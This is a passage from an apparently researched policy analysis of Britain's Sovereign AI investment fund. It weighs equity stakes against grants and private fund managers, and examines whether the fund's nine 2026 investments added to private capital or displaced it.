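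The argument that the public should profit from success is the one that depends most on the state owning shares. Without them, the state still collects taxes from a successful company and its staff, but only while they remain in Britain. Shares pay out even if the company leaves, so they also give the public some protection if the fund fails to keep companies in the country. In the earlier example, BTI received £64 million when another company bought the startup for £1 billion, and it would have received the same amount whether the buyer was American or British.

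Convertible grants, which the Treasury's guidance includes, are another way to get such a profit. They turn into shares once a company meets agreed conditions, such as raising a certain amount from private investors. The unit could have given its free supercomputer time on similar terms, but instead it negotiated rights of first refusal, which let it invest later at the new price. Kendall said it had negotiated five of these by the launch.

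It makes sense for the state to buy shares in a company and also give it free computing, if it buys the shares before the computing raises their price. In November 2026 the unit invested in Potential Sciences, a startup that designs medicines, and gave it free computing (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026). Suppose the state owns 10% of such a company and gives it supercomputer time worth £2 million. If the company's value rises by £20 million as a result, the state's shares gain £2 million, which covers the cost of the computing. If the state had granted only the computing, the whole gain would go to private shareholders.

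Ministers say private investors neglect companies that matter to Britain because much of the benefit goes to people other than the investors. The fund can only partly address this because it invests on market terms. It can help a company that is a good investment but has too few willing investors, or choose the more strategic of two good investments. A company that is valuable to the country but unprofitable for its shareholders would still need a grant, a contract or an openly subsidised investment.

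## The case for grants, private fund managers or other spending

Most of the fund's critics want Britain to have strong AI companies and disagree with the government mainly about the method. The state could give companies money without taking shares, let private fund managers choose the companies, or spend the £500 million on something else, such as cheaper electricity.

### What a grant can do that a share purchase can't

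Founders give up no equity in return for a grant. This matters most at the beginning, when a small investment buys a large share of the company.

Grants can also pay for research that is too early for any investor, including research that doesn't yet belong to a company. In the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell describes a study she and her colleagues did of researchers at 22 American universities, some of whom lost federal funding. Losing it nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech startup but doubled the chance of being an inventor on a patent. Howell thinks this is partly because companies replaced the government as funders and kept the results for themselves.

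An equity fund can do little to support early research, because there are no shares to buy, but the British government pays for it separately. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reported one such award in June.

Grants also spread the risk over more companies. James Wise, the unit's chair, said around the launch that the fund would invest in 40 to 50 companies, according to the news site 150sec. The cost of one £10 million share purchase would cover grants of $150,000 each to nearly 90 companies. Cohen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the US Department of Energy's grants to small companies and found evidence that the awards can also stimulate related work at companies that did not receive one.

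### Howell's study of American energy grants

The best evidence that small grants work comes from Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017), which studied the Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The programme is open to American companies with fewer than 500 employees. The government takes no shares and doesn't ask private investors to match its money. In 2013 a company could win up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show its idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million more.

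The effect of a grant is hard to measure because officials try to pick good companies, which would probably have done better than the others anyway. Howell addressed this by using the officials' confidential rankings. Each competition had 11 applicants on average, and officials ranked them without knowing how many would win. A separate office then decided the number of winners, usually one or two.

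Suppose a grant competition funded only the top two companies. The company ranked second got the money and the one ranked third got nothing, although officials had judged them almost equally good. One such pair proves little, but over many competitions the chance differences between near-winners and near-losers should cancel out, and any remaining gap is probably due to the grant. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

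An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), found that the first grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Every 100 first grants therefore led to about nine more companies with venture capital, at a cost of about $1.7 million in grants for each one. The table adds results from a follow-up for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), and from Howell's NBER summary.

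| Outcome | First grant (up to $150,000) | Second grant (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | From 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |
| Patents, weighted by later citations | Up about 250% | About doubled |
| Employees | Up 19% | No measurable effect |
| Payroll | Up 29% | No measurable effect |
| Revenue | Up 15% | No measurable effect |

The first grant helped most when the company was young, small and short of money. It helped repeat winners less, and its effect on patents fell by about a fifth for each award the company had already won.

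The results for the second grant are less reliable. Each competition had too few applicants to use the same method, so Howell compared winners with losers. This normally makes a grant look better than it is, so the figure for patents may be too high. Even with this bias, the comparison showed no visible effect on growth.

Howell doubts that the first grant helped companies by signalling their quality. The money itself probably made the difference, by paying for the work that showed whether the technology was feasible. Santoleri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about European research grants, and found that companies given only a "quality stamp", without money, did no better afterwards. These findings cast some doubt on the government's expectation that the unit's backing will work partly as a signal to private investors, though neither study tested whether a share purchase is a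 stronger signal.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

Howell compared companies that got a grant with similar ones that didn't, so her study can't show whether grants or share purchases are the better use of the same money. Her results are also most informative about companies near the cutoff for getting a grant. The effect could be quite different for an outstanding startup that several investors already want to back.

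A $150,000 grant is also too small to pay for training a large model. At October's rental price, it would buy about 55,000 hours on an H100 chip, which is enough for a useful experiment but only 5% of the maximum supercomputer time the unit gives one startup. A small grant could still help a company with a new chip design show that the idea works, which is closer to what Howell's energy companies were doing.

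The government can reply that the unit already awards grants and contracts as well as buying shares, and may spend more on the grants and contracts. Sovereign AI's *Our mission* explains the shares as a way for Britain to "share in your success".

Howell's findings on the second grant also support the government's case. Almost 40% of the companies that won a first grant never applied for a second, and a disproportionate number of these had venture capital. She blames the rules, which excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors, and neither condition applies to a share purchase.

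The evidence fits a sequence in which the state gives small grants to many companies and later buys shares in a few of them. Innovate UK makes grants at the earlier stage. The unit covers the later stage better, since its smallest share purchase, £1 million, is about nine times the size of the grants that worked well in Howell's study.

Howell's work also has a lesson for the unit's research contracts. She and three colleagues compared two kinds of US Air Force competition. In one, officials specified the technology they wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In the other, companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology, while winning a specific one had no measurable effect. The unit's first four challenges fall between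 the two, since each sets a broad problem and leaves the solution to the company.

### Letting private managers choose the companies

Another option is to keep investing public money in startups but let private managers, whose income depends on the results, choose the companies. The British Business Bank has long worked this way.

A private manager proposes a new fund to the bank. If the bank likes the proposal and the manager's record, it promises a large sum early, called a cornerstone commitment. This lets the fund reach its first close, the point at which it has enough promises to start investing, and makes it easier to persuade private investors to join. The manager then chooses the companies. The bank's main programme for early-stage investment, Enterprise Capital Funds, has backed 52 funds.

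In 2026 the British Business Bank announced that it would back the third fund of SuperSeed, a London venture firm (*SuperSeed launches Physical AI seed fund with up to £50m cornerstone commitment*). The fund will make seed investments in AI for factories, energy, construction and autonomous machines. This overlaps with the unit's own work, because the October Budget added a similar field to its priorities. All of SuperSeed's partners have founded and sold technology companies, and the bank backed the firm's second fund in 2022.

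The bank also makes these funds more attractive to private investors by giving them a better deal than it takes for itself. Its chief executive, Louis Taylor, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry *Financing and scaling UK science and technology* (2025) that the bank accepts a lower return at first and catches up later if the fund does well.

Suppose the bank and private investors each put £50 million into a fund that makes a profit of £40 million, ignoring the manager's fees. An equal split would give each side £20 million. Under terms invented for this example, private investors get £30 million and the bank £10 million, so the state gives up £10 million. If the profit is £100 million, the first £40 million is divided the same way, the bank takes all of the next £20 million, and the two sides share the rest equally. Each side then gets £50 million, the same as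 under an equal split.

Taylor said that over ten years the bank had attracted more than £4 of private money for every £1 of its own, though private investors might have provided some of that anyway. Fund managers also charge fees, usually 2% a year. On a £50 million commitment, that would come to about £10 million over ten years, on top of the manager's share of any profit.

### Lerner's argument about bad design

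*The Boulevard of Broken Dreams*, by the Harvard economist Josh Lerner, is the best-known account of why public venture programmes go wrong. Lerner does not oppose them in principle, and he credits governments with a key part in creating Silicon Valley and the startup industries of Tel Aviv and Singapore. But he counts dozens or even hundreds of disappointments for each success, and thinks many of the failures were predictable from how governments designed the programmes.

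Some programmes made poor decisions. Malaysia opened a huge biotechnology complex in 2005 without much thought about who would use it, and people came to call it the "Valley of the Bio-Ghosts". In others, the people running the scheme took the benefit for themselves. Australia subsidised business incubators in 1999 to help startups, but the startups often had to buy the incubators' own overpriced services.

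Lerner's main remedy is to let the market direct the money by requiring private investors to put in a substantial amount alongside the state. This makes it harder for officials to support an industry or region that nobody else believes in. He cites Israel's Yozma programme and a New Zealand seed fund, which largely met their goals. The table compares some of his other advice with what the unit does.

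| Lerner's advice | The unit |
|---|---|
| Require substantial private money | Invests alongside private firms, apparently with no fixed minimum for their share |
| Keep elected politicians out of individual decisions | Ministers set the mission and budget but don't take part in deals |
| Make managers' rewards depend on results | Pay and any profit share not published |
| Allow many years for results | Budget appears to cover four years |
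| Keep restrictions on companies' location light | No duty to stay in Britain |
| Make the programme neither too small to matter nor so large that it swamps private investors | About £125 million a year, against about £6 billion of venture investment in British AI |

The unit does fairly well by this list, so Lerner's argument isn't a general case against it. Its clearest weakness is incentives, because nobody outside government can tell whether the people choosing the companies gain or lose from the results.

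Lerner also wants programmes to test whether they work, ideally with the method Howell used. The unit could test its offer of free supercomputer time this way. It had received more than 200 applications by June 2026, and if it scored them, it could later compare the companies just above the cutoff with those just below. The method would be much harder to use for share purchases, because 40 to 50 companies are too few and the fund doesn't choose them in ranked competitions.

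Lerner does not always favour private managers either. Several American states hired an outside firm to spread their money across venture funds, and he found that its fees, though only about 1% a year, often took much of the return. The British Business Bank avoids this extra layer of fees by choosing the funds itself.

The government replies that private managers overlook the wider benefit to Britain and can't match the unit's other help. Howell's research partly supports the first point. She found that private funders tend to choose projects with fewer benefits for other firms. She also studied tax credits for angels, wealthy people who invest their own money in startups. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but don't seem to have led to more high-tech companies or jobs, partly because the extra money went to slow-growing firms.

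Taylor's evidence gives more support to the government's case. He said that much of the private money the bank had attracted was American, and that companies tend to move towards the source of their money just as they become important to the economy. The bank has invested directly in companies for several years, and Taylor wanted it to start leading funding rounds and setting the price. The bank has the most experience of investing through private managers, and it no longer thinks that method is enough.

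### Is £500 million too little?

Many critics would keep the fund but think it is too small to achieve much. Travers Smith called it "not transformative on its own". CMS compared its £500 million with the European Union's plan to raise €200 billion of public and private money for AI, and with Microsoft's plan to spend more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure over a few years. Lavanya Rangarajan, of the think tank Policy Connect, welcomed the fund but wrote that Britain needed "a great deal more", starting with forward-looking legislation.

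*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on an open letter that a group of companies sent to the prime minister and the AI minister in September 2026. The companies asked for at least £20 billion over five years for British computing, electricity, data centres and networks. That is £4 billion a year, 32 times the yearly average of the unit's original four-year budget, although it includes purchase guarantees and joint investment as well as direct spending. The signatories would probably compete for some of the money, and several, including HPE and Leonardo, are foreign. The unit had already given supercomputer time to another signatory, Cosine.

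The trade body UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, was more worried about the lack of an overall plan. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) quoted its chief executive, Tim Flagg, two days before the October Budget. He welcomed the fund, the action plan and the plan for AI hardware, but said that "nothing joins them together". He feared that Britain would become a "vassal state" of the countries that control AI infrastructure. The department that had run all three was broken up in July, which probably made coordination harder.

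Sovereign AI replies that Britain will succeed "not by outspending larger economies" but by concentrating on fields where it can win. A £10 million investment matters to a company worth £50 million, even if it would be negligible to Microsoft. The government also spends on AI in other ways. *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* (Koopman, 2026) reported a separate hardware package in June that was more than twice the size of the unit's original budget.

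The reply is convincing if the aim is to help a few dozen companies grow, but much less so for ministers' larger claims, such as protecting people from economic shocks. The objection about size is also hard to reconcile with a call to spend the money elsewhere. If £500 million is too little to matter in AI investment, it will matter even less in a larger field such as energy.

### Electricity, government purchasing and taxes

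Data centres need a lot of electricity, which is expensive in Britain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* warned in 2025 that the country would probably miss its target of 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030 because of slow planning decisions, a shortage of grid connections and the price of industrial energy. A week before the unit's launch, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data centre project, citing energy costs and regulation.

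Cutting the price of electricity by £50 per megawatt-hour for 6 gigawatts of data centres would cost about £2.6 billion a year if they ran at full power all year. At that rate, the unit's £500 million would last about ten weeks. Faster planning and grid connections would probably do more for the money, and ministers could pursue these without closing the fund.

Other critics think the state could help startups more as a customer. In the Lords debate of 1 June 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that the unit's chair had promised startups a guaranteed route to government contracts, while the AI minister admitted that startups found it too hard to sell to government. According to Parallel Parliament, he asked when ministers would reform G-Cloud, the system through which public bodies buy cloud services, and whether "sovereign AI" would be just a slogan without that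 reform. Rangarajan reports similar complaints from several industries and says slow purchasing is pushing companies to move abroad.

Baroness Lloyd replied that G-Cloud had to deliver value for money and security, and did not select or exclude suppliers purely by nationality. She also said work was under way to make the government an early customer of important startups. The unit's scheme for research contracts opened three months later, but it addresses only part of the complaint because it pays only for prototypes.

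Some industry figures think Britain should focus less on building AI and more on using it. In IT Brief UK's *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts* (2026), Tarek Nseir of the consultancy Valliance said that too little was being done to get AI into existing businesses, and that the pursuit of sovereignty must not become a "blocker" to working with American providers. The article reports that only about one in six British businesses uses AI in its core operations. Wider use would probably raise productivity sooner than a portfolio of startups could, but it would not protect businesses if a foreign supplier cut them off.

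Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, listed seven countries that were investing in their own AI models and asked whether the fund might do the same for Britain. Lloyd replied that the fund was only one part of the government's approach and would concentrate on areas where Britain could have an advantage, including new kinds of model. She did not promise a national model.

150sec made the harshest criticism, calling the fund a "vanity investment fund" that could not make up for high taxes and regulation. It misleadingly compared Britain's 25% tax on company profits with California's 8.84%, leaving out the 21% federal tax that brings the total in California to about 28%. Young AI companies also rarely have profits to tax. The article's argument is stronger on capital gains tax, which founders pay when they sell their shares, and which the government raised in October 2024.

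### Money for later rounds

The most widely supported objection is the shortage of later-stage capital, and the government largely accepts it. In November 2025 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Bleeding to death* called the failure to scale science and technology companies a "growth emergency". Taylor had told the committee's inquiry that British companies raise about half as much in each round as similar American ones. In the June debate Lord Ranger, a Conservative peer who invests in startups, asked what would keep companies' headquarters in Britain once they outgrew the fund's help. Lloyd pointed to public supercomputers, government purchasing and special zones for data centres, but did not mention capital for later rounds.

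Ministers have mostly looked to other institutions for that capital. The British Business Bank received new money in 2025, which lets it put £50 million or £60 million into a funding round of about £200 million. It has also been setting up the British Growth Partnership so that pension funds can invest alongside it in growing companies. *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* (Dina, 2026) reports that Kendall promised legal reforms in June 2026 to steer more institutional money into British technology firms.

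Lerner would be wary of going much further. He argues that forcing pension funds to invest locally rewards managers who can't raise money elsewhere, and can give a small market more capital than it can use well. Taylor also warned that a sudden increase in pension money would be damaging, though he thought the amount could grow steadily without harm.

The unit could move its own money to later rounds, but £500 million would pay for only ten investments of £50 million, instead of the 40 to 50 smaller ones that Wise described. Investing in later rounds would also largely duplicate the bank's work.

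## Whether public money adds to private investment or replaces it

By early December 2026 the fund had joined funding rounds at nine companies. The six rounds with published totals together raised $4.54 billion, or about £3.4 billion. Even if the fund put its stated maximum of £10 million into each of the six, other investors supplied about £56 for every £1 of its money. The fund would get much the same ratio by joining large rounds that were going to happen anyway, so the ratio alone is not good evidence that the fund attracts private capital.

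Economists use "additionality" to mean the investment or activity that would not have happened without public money. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on what the company and its investors would otherwise have done.

### What each side has to show

Suppose a startup raises £50 million, with £10 million from the state and £40 million from private investors. The press release would be the same in every row of this table.

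| Private money available without the state | Change in private investment | Change in the company's total | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | −£10 million | None | Crowding out |
| £40 million | None | +£10 million | Neither |
| £30 million | +£10 million | +£20 million | Crowding in |

Public investment crowds out private investment when the state takes shares that private investors would have bought, and crowds it in when some private investors join only because the state does.

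If the state buys £10 million of shares that a private investor would have bought, the investor still has £10 million to invest. British startups as a group gain £10 million if the investor puts that money into another of them, but nothing if it goes to a company in California. The state can therefore crowd out investors at one company without reducing total investment in British startups.

Public money can also add something in less visible ways. It might help a funding round close six months earlier, or allow a company to attempt harder research than its private backers would have paid for.

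The fund's supporters therefore need to show that, without it, some of its companies would have raised less, waited longer or dropped part of their plans. Critics need to show that private investors were ready to supply all the money on similar terms, and that they did not then invest it in other British startups. The government has more to prove, since Treasury rules require departments to explain why private investors have not provided the money.

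Subsidy law complicates this, because the fund also needs evidence that a private investor would have accepted the same deal. The fund can meet both conditions if private investors accept the price but can't provide all the money the company wants. A company that wants £50 million but finds only £30 million at a fair price is a good case for public money, unlike one that is turning investors away.

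### The nine investments

| Company | Announced (2026) | Round | Valuation | Main private investors | Other public investors | State's amount public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April, with the full round on 20 August | $100m seed | Undisclosed | Atomico (lead), Plural, DCVC | ARIA, in an earlier round | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April | $1.1bn seed | Unclear | Sequoia, Lightspeed, NVIDIA, Google, Index | British Business Bank | Only the bank's $20m |
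| Isomorphic Labs | 12 May | $2.1bn Series B | Unclear | Thrive (lead), Alphabet, GV, CapitalG | MGX (Abu Dhabi), Temasek (Singapore) | No |
| CuspAI | July | $450m Series B | $2.6bn, as reported in June | Bezos Expeditions | Unclear | No |
| OLIX | 30 July | Nine figures | Over $1bn | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Augur | 14 October | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Potential Sciences | 5 November | Eight figures | Unclear | Twin Path Ventures, Nauta Capital, Portfolio Ventures | None named | No |
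| Fractile | 11 November | $720m Series C | About $7bn | Thrive, Lightspeed, Redpoint and Founders Fund (leads) | British Business Bank | No |
| Agon | 23 November | $70m Series A | $450m | Northzone (lead), Lakestar, XYZ, Lux Capital | National Security Strategic Investment Fund | No |

The government has given little publicity to the investment in Isomorphic Labs, the drug design company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Isomorphic Labs (2026) named the fund among its new investors, and the company appears in Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*, a page of job openings at the fund's companies. Counting this investment brings the total to five by the end of July, which matches the official count.

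The fund's contribution is missing in all nine cases because the government treats it as commercially sensitive. The table below shows what share of each round the fund would have supplied if it had invested £10 million (about $13.3 million).

| Company | Fund's share of the round at £10 million |
|---|---|
| Agon | 19% |
| Callosum | 13% |
| CuspAI | 3% |
| Fractile | 1.8% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 1.2% |
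| Isomorphic Labs | 0.6% |

The fund's money is too small to have made much difference to what four of the six companies could afford. The same is probably true of OLIX, because it raised at least 100 million pounds or dollars.

### Companies that investors already wanted

Money for British AI was generally plentiful. *AI dominates UK smaller business equity market with record investment share*, the British Business Bank's summary of its yearly survey, reports that AI companies received 44% of all equity investment in smaller businesses in 2025, or about £5.4 billion of £12.3 billion. Investment in AI deals had risen by 48% in a year. But the ten largest fundraisings across all industries took nearly a quarter of the total, while seed deals fell by 27%. A public investor looking for gaps would therefore focus on small early rounds, but four of the fund's six rounds with a published total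 raised $450 million or more.

At CuspAI, which uses AI to design new materials, most of the private money seems to have been in place before the fund invested. On 17 June Business Matters' *Bezos bets on Cambridge as Cuspai's AI materials hunt hits $2.6bn* (2026) reported a $400 million round that included money from Jeff Bezos's investment company. In July Sovereign AI (2026) announced that the fund had joined and put the total at $450 million. The extra $50 million is nearly four times the fund's limit, so other investors must have supplied most of that too. The fund may have agreed to invest before June and announced it later, but the company was clearly not struggling to find backers.

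OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year. Sovereign AI (2026) itself says that round made the company a unicorn (a startup worth more than $1 billion) and showed confidence from leading technology investors. Isomorphic Labs could draw on its existing backer Alphabet, Google's parent company. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reported new support from sovereign wealth funds, which manage money on behalf of countries and can invest far more than the British fund.

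A fund that avoided every company private investors liked would end up with the companies they had rejected, and would probably lose its money. The unit also has to satisfy subsidy law, which favours funding rounds with strong private investors. But a fund can back companies that private investors like, comply with subsidy law, and still prefer rounds that are short of money. The public record doesn't show that this unit does.

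### What a small investment could change at Ineffable Intelligence

The amounts are clearest for Ineffable Intelligence, because the British Business Bank published its contribution. It invested $20 million in a $1.1 billion round, or about 1.8%. The fund also invested, and if it invested its maximum, the two public investors together supplied $33.3 million, or 3% of the round.

Without the public money, the company would still have raised almost $1.07 billion. If it spends the whole round evenly over three years, the public money pays for about five weeks of work. One of the ten private investors the bank named might well have bought the extra shares.

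The best case for the investment therefore has to rest on something other than the amount, perhaps the signal that state backing sends to others. Investors such as Sequoia and NVIDIA did not need that signal, because the company's founder, David Silver, had led reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) at Google DeepMind and helped create AlphaGo, the system that beat the world champion at Go. The signal could mean more to a hospital or government department deciding whether to work with a new company, though there is no evidence of that yet.

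A better argument is that investing gives both the company and the state access. Tech.eu reported at the launch that James Wise, the unit's chair, told founders it would "introduce them to the best investors in the world". Ineffable already had those investors, but it may still want quick visas and contacts in government. As a shareholder, the state may see the company's accounts and plans, and it has a better chance of investing in later rounds. Officials trying to understand a new kind of AI could learn a good deal this way for a few million pounds. Some of this access would be available without shares, since the unit already gives other companies computing time and visa refunds.

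The third argument, that the public will share in the gains, doesn't depend on additionality. If the shares rise fivefold, the bank's $20 million becomes $100 million (before dilution), whether or not anyone else would have bought them. If the state displaced an American investor, Britain also keeps a profit that might otherwise have gone abroad, but if it displaced a British pension fund, the profit has only moved from one group of British people to another.

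A share of the gains is a respectable reason to invest, but it doesn't support the claim that the fund helps British AI to grow. A fund that invested only for returns, as an ordinary savings fund does, should also be free to buy shares in promising companies anywhere in the world.

### Smaller rounds and an early commitment

The argument that public money added to private investment is stronger for Callosum, whose software divides AI tasks among different kinds of chip. The fund announced its investment on 16 April (Sovereign AI, *Our first investments*, 2026). Talks about a round of up to $100 million became public in May (Dina, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*, 2026), and the company announced a round of that size in August. The fund may therefore have committed before Atomico, the lead investor. If it did, its decision could have encouraged the other investors.

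The fund's share of the round may also have been large enough to matter. *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026), an article on the finance site HedgeCo, reports that Bloomberg called the state's investment "significant". However, private investors had already backed Callosum in February, when the venture firm Plural led a $10.25 million round that included money from ARIA. It is also unclear whether the fund's April investment was an early part of the $100 million or a separate purchase.

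Potential Sciences raised a much smaller round. The Cabinet Office described it as eight figures, or between 10 million and 100 million, and the private backers it named are mostly smaller firms and individuals. If the total was near the bottom of that range, even a few million pounds from the fund would have been a large part of it. The free supercomputer time also matters, because the company uses calculations from physics instead of laboratory data.

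Agon, which builds simulations for testing military AI, raised $70 million in a round that included the two state funds. Their combined contribution is not public (Wraight, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, 2026), but it could easily have been a large part of the total. If each invested £10 million, together they provided 38% of the round. Backing from a national security fund might also reassure other investors that armed forces will buy the product. But Business Quarter's *UK funds join Agon's $70m defence round* (2026) names Northzone as the lead investor and reports that Agon's chairman increased an earlier investment, so the company had committed backers besides the state funds.

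Too little is public about Augur to judge whether the fund's money added to private investment or replaced it. Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) reported that the company received an investment and access to a supercomputer. According to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur*, the company will use the supercomputer to train its software on data from many cameras at once, so that the software can spot unusual behaviour in public places.

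### The report of "hundreds of millions" for Fractile

Fractile would be a very different case if the fund were investing "hundreds of millions of pounds" in the chip designer, as the Telegraph reported shortly before the official announcement. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile* summarised the Telegraph's story.

The smallest sum that phrase could mean is £200 million. The table compares it with the fund's other figures.

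| Compared with | £200 million would be |
|---|---|
| The stated limit for one investment (£10 million) | 20 times as much |
| The unit's original budget (£500 million) | 40% |
| The unit's budget with £140 million added | 31% |
| The lowest estimate of the money for shares after the Budget (£278 million) | 72% |
| Fractile's whole round ($720 million, or about £541 million) | 37% |

A fund that planned to back 40 to 50 companies would be unlikely to provide a third of Fractile's funding round. Twelve days after announcing the deal, the government still described its typical investment as £1–10 million. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) reports that four private investors led the round, which doesn't suggest that the company needed that much from the state.

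The report is therefore probably wrong about the fund's share, perhaps because the journalist mistook the size of the whole round for the public part. The British Business Bank's money alone would not make up the difference, since its chief executive has talked of contributing £50–60 million to a round of about £200 million.

Still, the Telegraph's source evidently knew something about the deal, because the paper put the round at around $700 million and the valuation at $6.5 billion, both close to the later figures. The government's word "typical" also allows for exceptions. Fractile's filings at Companies House should eventually show how many shares the state bought and at what price. If the state paid £200 million, crowding out becomes a much more serious concern, because several private firms could have bought those shares.

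### What happened in Canada

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from Canada. From the 1980s, the federal government and several provinces gave tax credits to people who put their savings into venture funds sponsored by trade unions. At a common combined rate of 30%, a person who invested C$1,000 got C$300 back in tax, so they would break even if the fund lost 30% of the money.

Private funds had no such subsidy. When a subsidised fund and a private fund wanted the same company, the subsidised fund could offer a higher price, and the private fund either paid too much or lost the deal. Private funds' returns fell, so their investors gave them less money for the next fund.

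Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh tested this explanation in *Crowding out private equity* (2006), using Canadian data from 1977 to 2001. They found that the union-sponsored funds had displaced other venture investors, probably so much that Canada ended up with less venture capital in total. In the earlier example, this would mean that the state added £10 million and private investors withdrew more than £10 million.

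The British fund is unlikely to do this much damage. The Canadian funds grew to about half of the country's venture capital, whereas the British fund's £125 million a year is about 2% of venture investment in British AI. The fund also aims to pay market prices, usually alongside private investors, so it has less scope to bid prices up. It could still affect private investment in a narrow field such as AI chips, where there are few British companies and the fund has already backed two.

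### What studies across countries found

James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann found a more favourable result in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015). They studied companies in 25 countries that received venture capital from 2000 to 2008, and compared those with only private backers, only government backers, and both.

Companies with both government and private venture backers raised more money than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only government backers. Places with more government venture capital also had more venture-backed companies and more funding per company. If government money had mainly replaced private investment, adding more of it would have left these totals roughly unchanged. Companies with mixed backing were also more likely to go public or be acquired, largely because they had raised more.

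This is good evidence against the idea that public venture capital always crowds out private money, but it is less helpful for judging the British fund. A government investor that joins the largest rounds will back companies that raise more than others, even if its involvement has no effect on the amount. The researchers used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but they couldn't assign government investors to companies at random.

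The three economists' 2010 working paper of the same title contains a result closer to the fund's design. Companies that got a moderate share of their money from the state did better than privately backed ones, while those that got a large share did worse. The worse results came mostly from periods when private venture capital was plentiful. Companies did better only when the state money came through venture firms that governments supported but did not own outright.

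These findings are partly encouraging for the fund, because it usually takes a small share of a round. They are less encouraging because it makes its equity investments through BTI, a government-owned company, and because private money for AI was plentiful in 2026. The findings would favour the British Business Bank's practice of backing private managers over having officials buy stakes directly. But the research covers all kinds of venture investment in years when AI startups were a small part of the market, so it is only a rough guide.

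European studies give some support to the argument about signals. In *Governmental venture capital in Europe* (2016), Massimiliano Guerini and Anita Quas matched young technology companies that had government venture money with similar companies that didn't. The government-backed companies were more likely to attract private venture capital afterwards. This finding applies much better to a young company that few investors have heard of, such as a university spinout, than to Isomorphic Labs. Matching also can't account for strengths that officials may have noticed but that don't appear in the data, such as an impressive founder.

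In *Governmental and independent venture capital investments in Europe* (2017), Cumming, Luca Grilli and Samuele Murtinu found that European companies with both private and government backers were the most likely to be sold or listed, followed by those with only private backers and then those with only government backers. This supports the fund's practice of investing alongside private firms, but it doesn't show how much the government's money contributed to the companies' success.

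*From funding gaps to thin markets* (2009), a report by Paul Nightingale and colleagues for the innovation charity Nesta and the venture capital trade body, compared companies backed by British schemes that mixed public and private money with similar companies outside the schemes. It found that the schemes had a small positive effect on company performance. The British Business Bank, which now runs most such schemes, usually describes its effect as a ratio. It plans to invest £13 billion over five years, "unlocking" around £26 billion of private capital. Describing that capital as "unlocked" assumes that private investors would not have invested it otherwise.

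### The claim about Innovate UK's grants

Sovereign AI makes the same assumption when it argues that public backing attracts private money. As "early evidence", it cites the Investor Partnerships programme, which it says "leveraged" £1.25 billion with £100 million of grants. The unit wants to exceed that ratio of £12.50 for every £1.

Even if the figure is accurate, it may show very little about the effect of the grants, which depends on how much the same companies would have raised without them.

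| Later investment without the grants | Investment the grants caused | For each £1 of grant |
|---|---|---|
| £1.25 billion | None | £0 |
| £1 billion | £250 million | £2.50 |
| £625 million | £625 million | £6.25 |
| None | £1.25 billion | £12.50 |

The unit's claim is right only in the last row, and that row is hard to believe because of how the programme works. Innovate UK gives these grants alongside investment from private firms it has chosen as partners, so a professional investor has usually decided to back a company by the time it gets the grant. Companies selected this way would have raised a good deal of money anyway.

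In Sabrina Howell's study of American energy grants, only about nine of every 19 winners that later raised venture capital did so because of the grant. If the same proportion applied to Innovate UK's programme, the grants would have caused about £590 million of the £1.25 billion. That would still be an excellent result, but the true share could be much lower, because Howell's companies did not need a private investor lined up to get a grant.

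A total can also depend heavily on one or two successes. If a single company in the programme raised £500 million, leaving it out would lower the ratio from 12.5 to 7.5. The unit doesn't give the number of companies or the size of their later rounds, and it doesn't compare them with companies that didn't get into the programme.

Even if these grants were proven to have an effect, that finding would not apply to the fund. Small companies use Innovate UK's money for research that might make them ready for investors, while many of the fund's companies already had hundreds of millions of dollars on offer.

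### A comparison that could settle the question

Howell's cutoff method doesn't suit the fund's share purchases, but the fund could compare its companies with two other groups.

One comparison group would be companies that the Investment Committee approved but that completed their rounds without the fund, perhaps because there was no room left. The committee thought these were as good as the companies it backed, but they would probably have had unusually eager private investors, which would make the fund look less useful than it was. The other would be companies that the committee narrowly rejected. These were probably a little weaker to begin with, which would make the fund look more useful than it was. If the fund's companies raised more than both groups over the next three to five years, it would be hard to argue that the fund made no difference.

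The small number of companies would still be a problem. Suppose a study compares 45 companies in the fund with 45 others, and half of the others go on to raise another round. Nearly 80% of the fund's companies would have to do the same for the study to have a good chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. The study could miss a smaller benefit that was real and worth the money.

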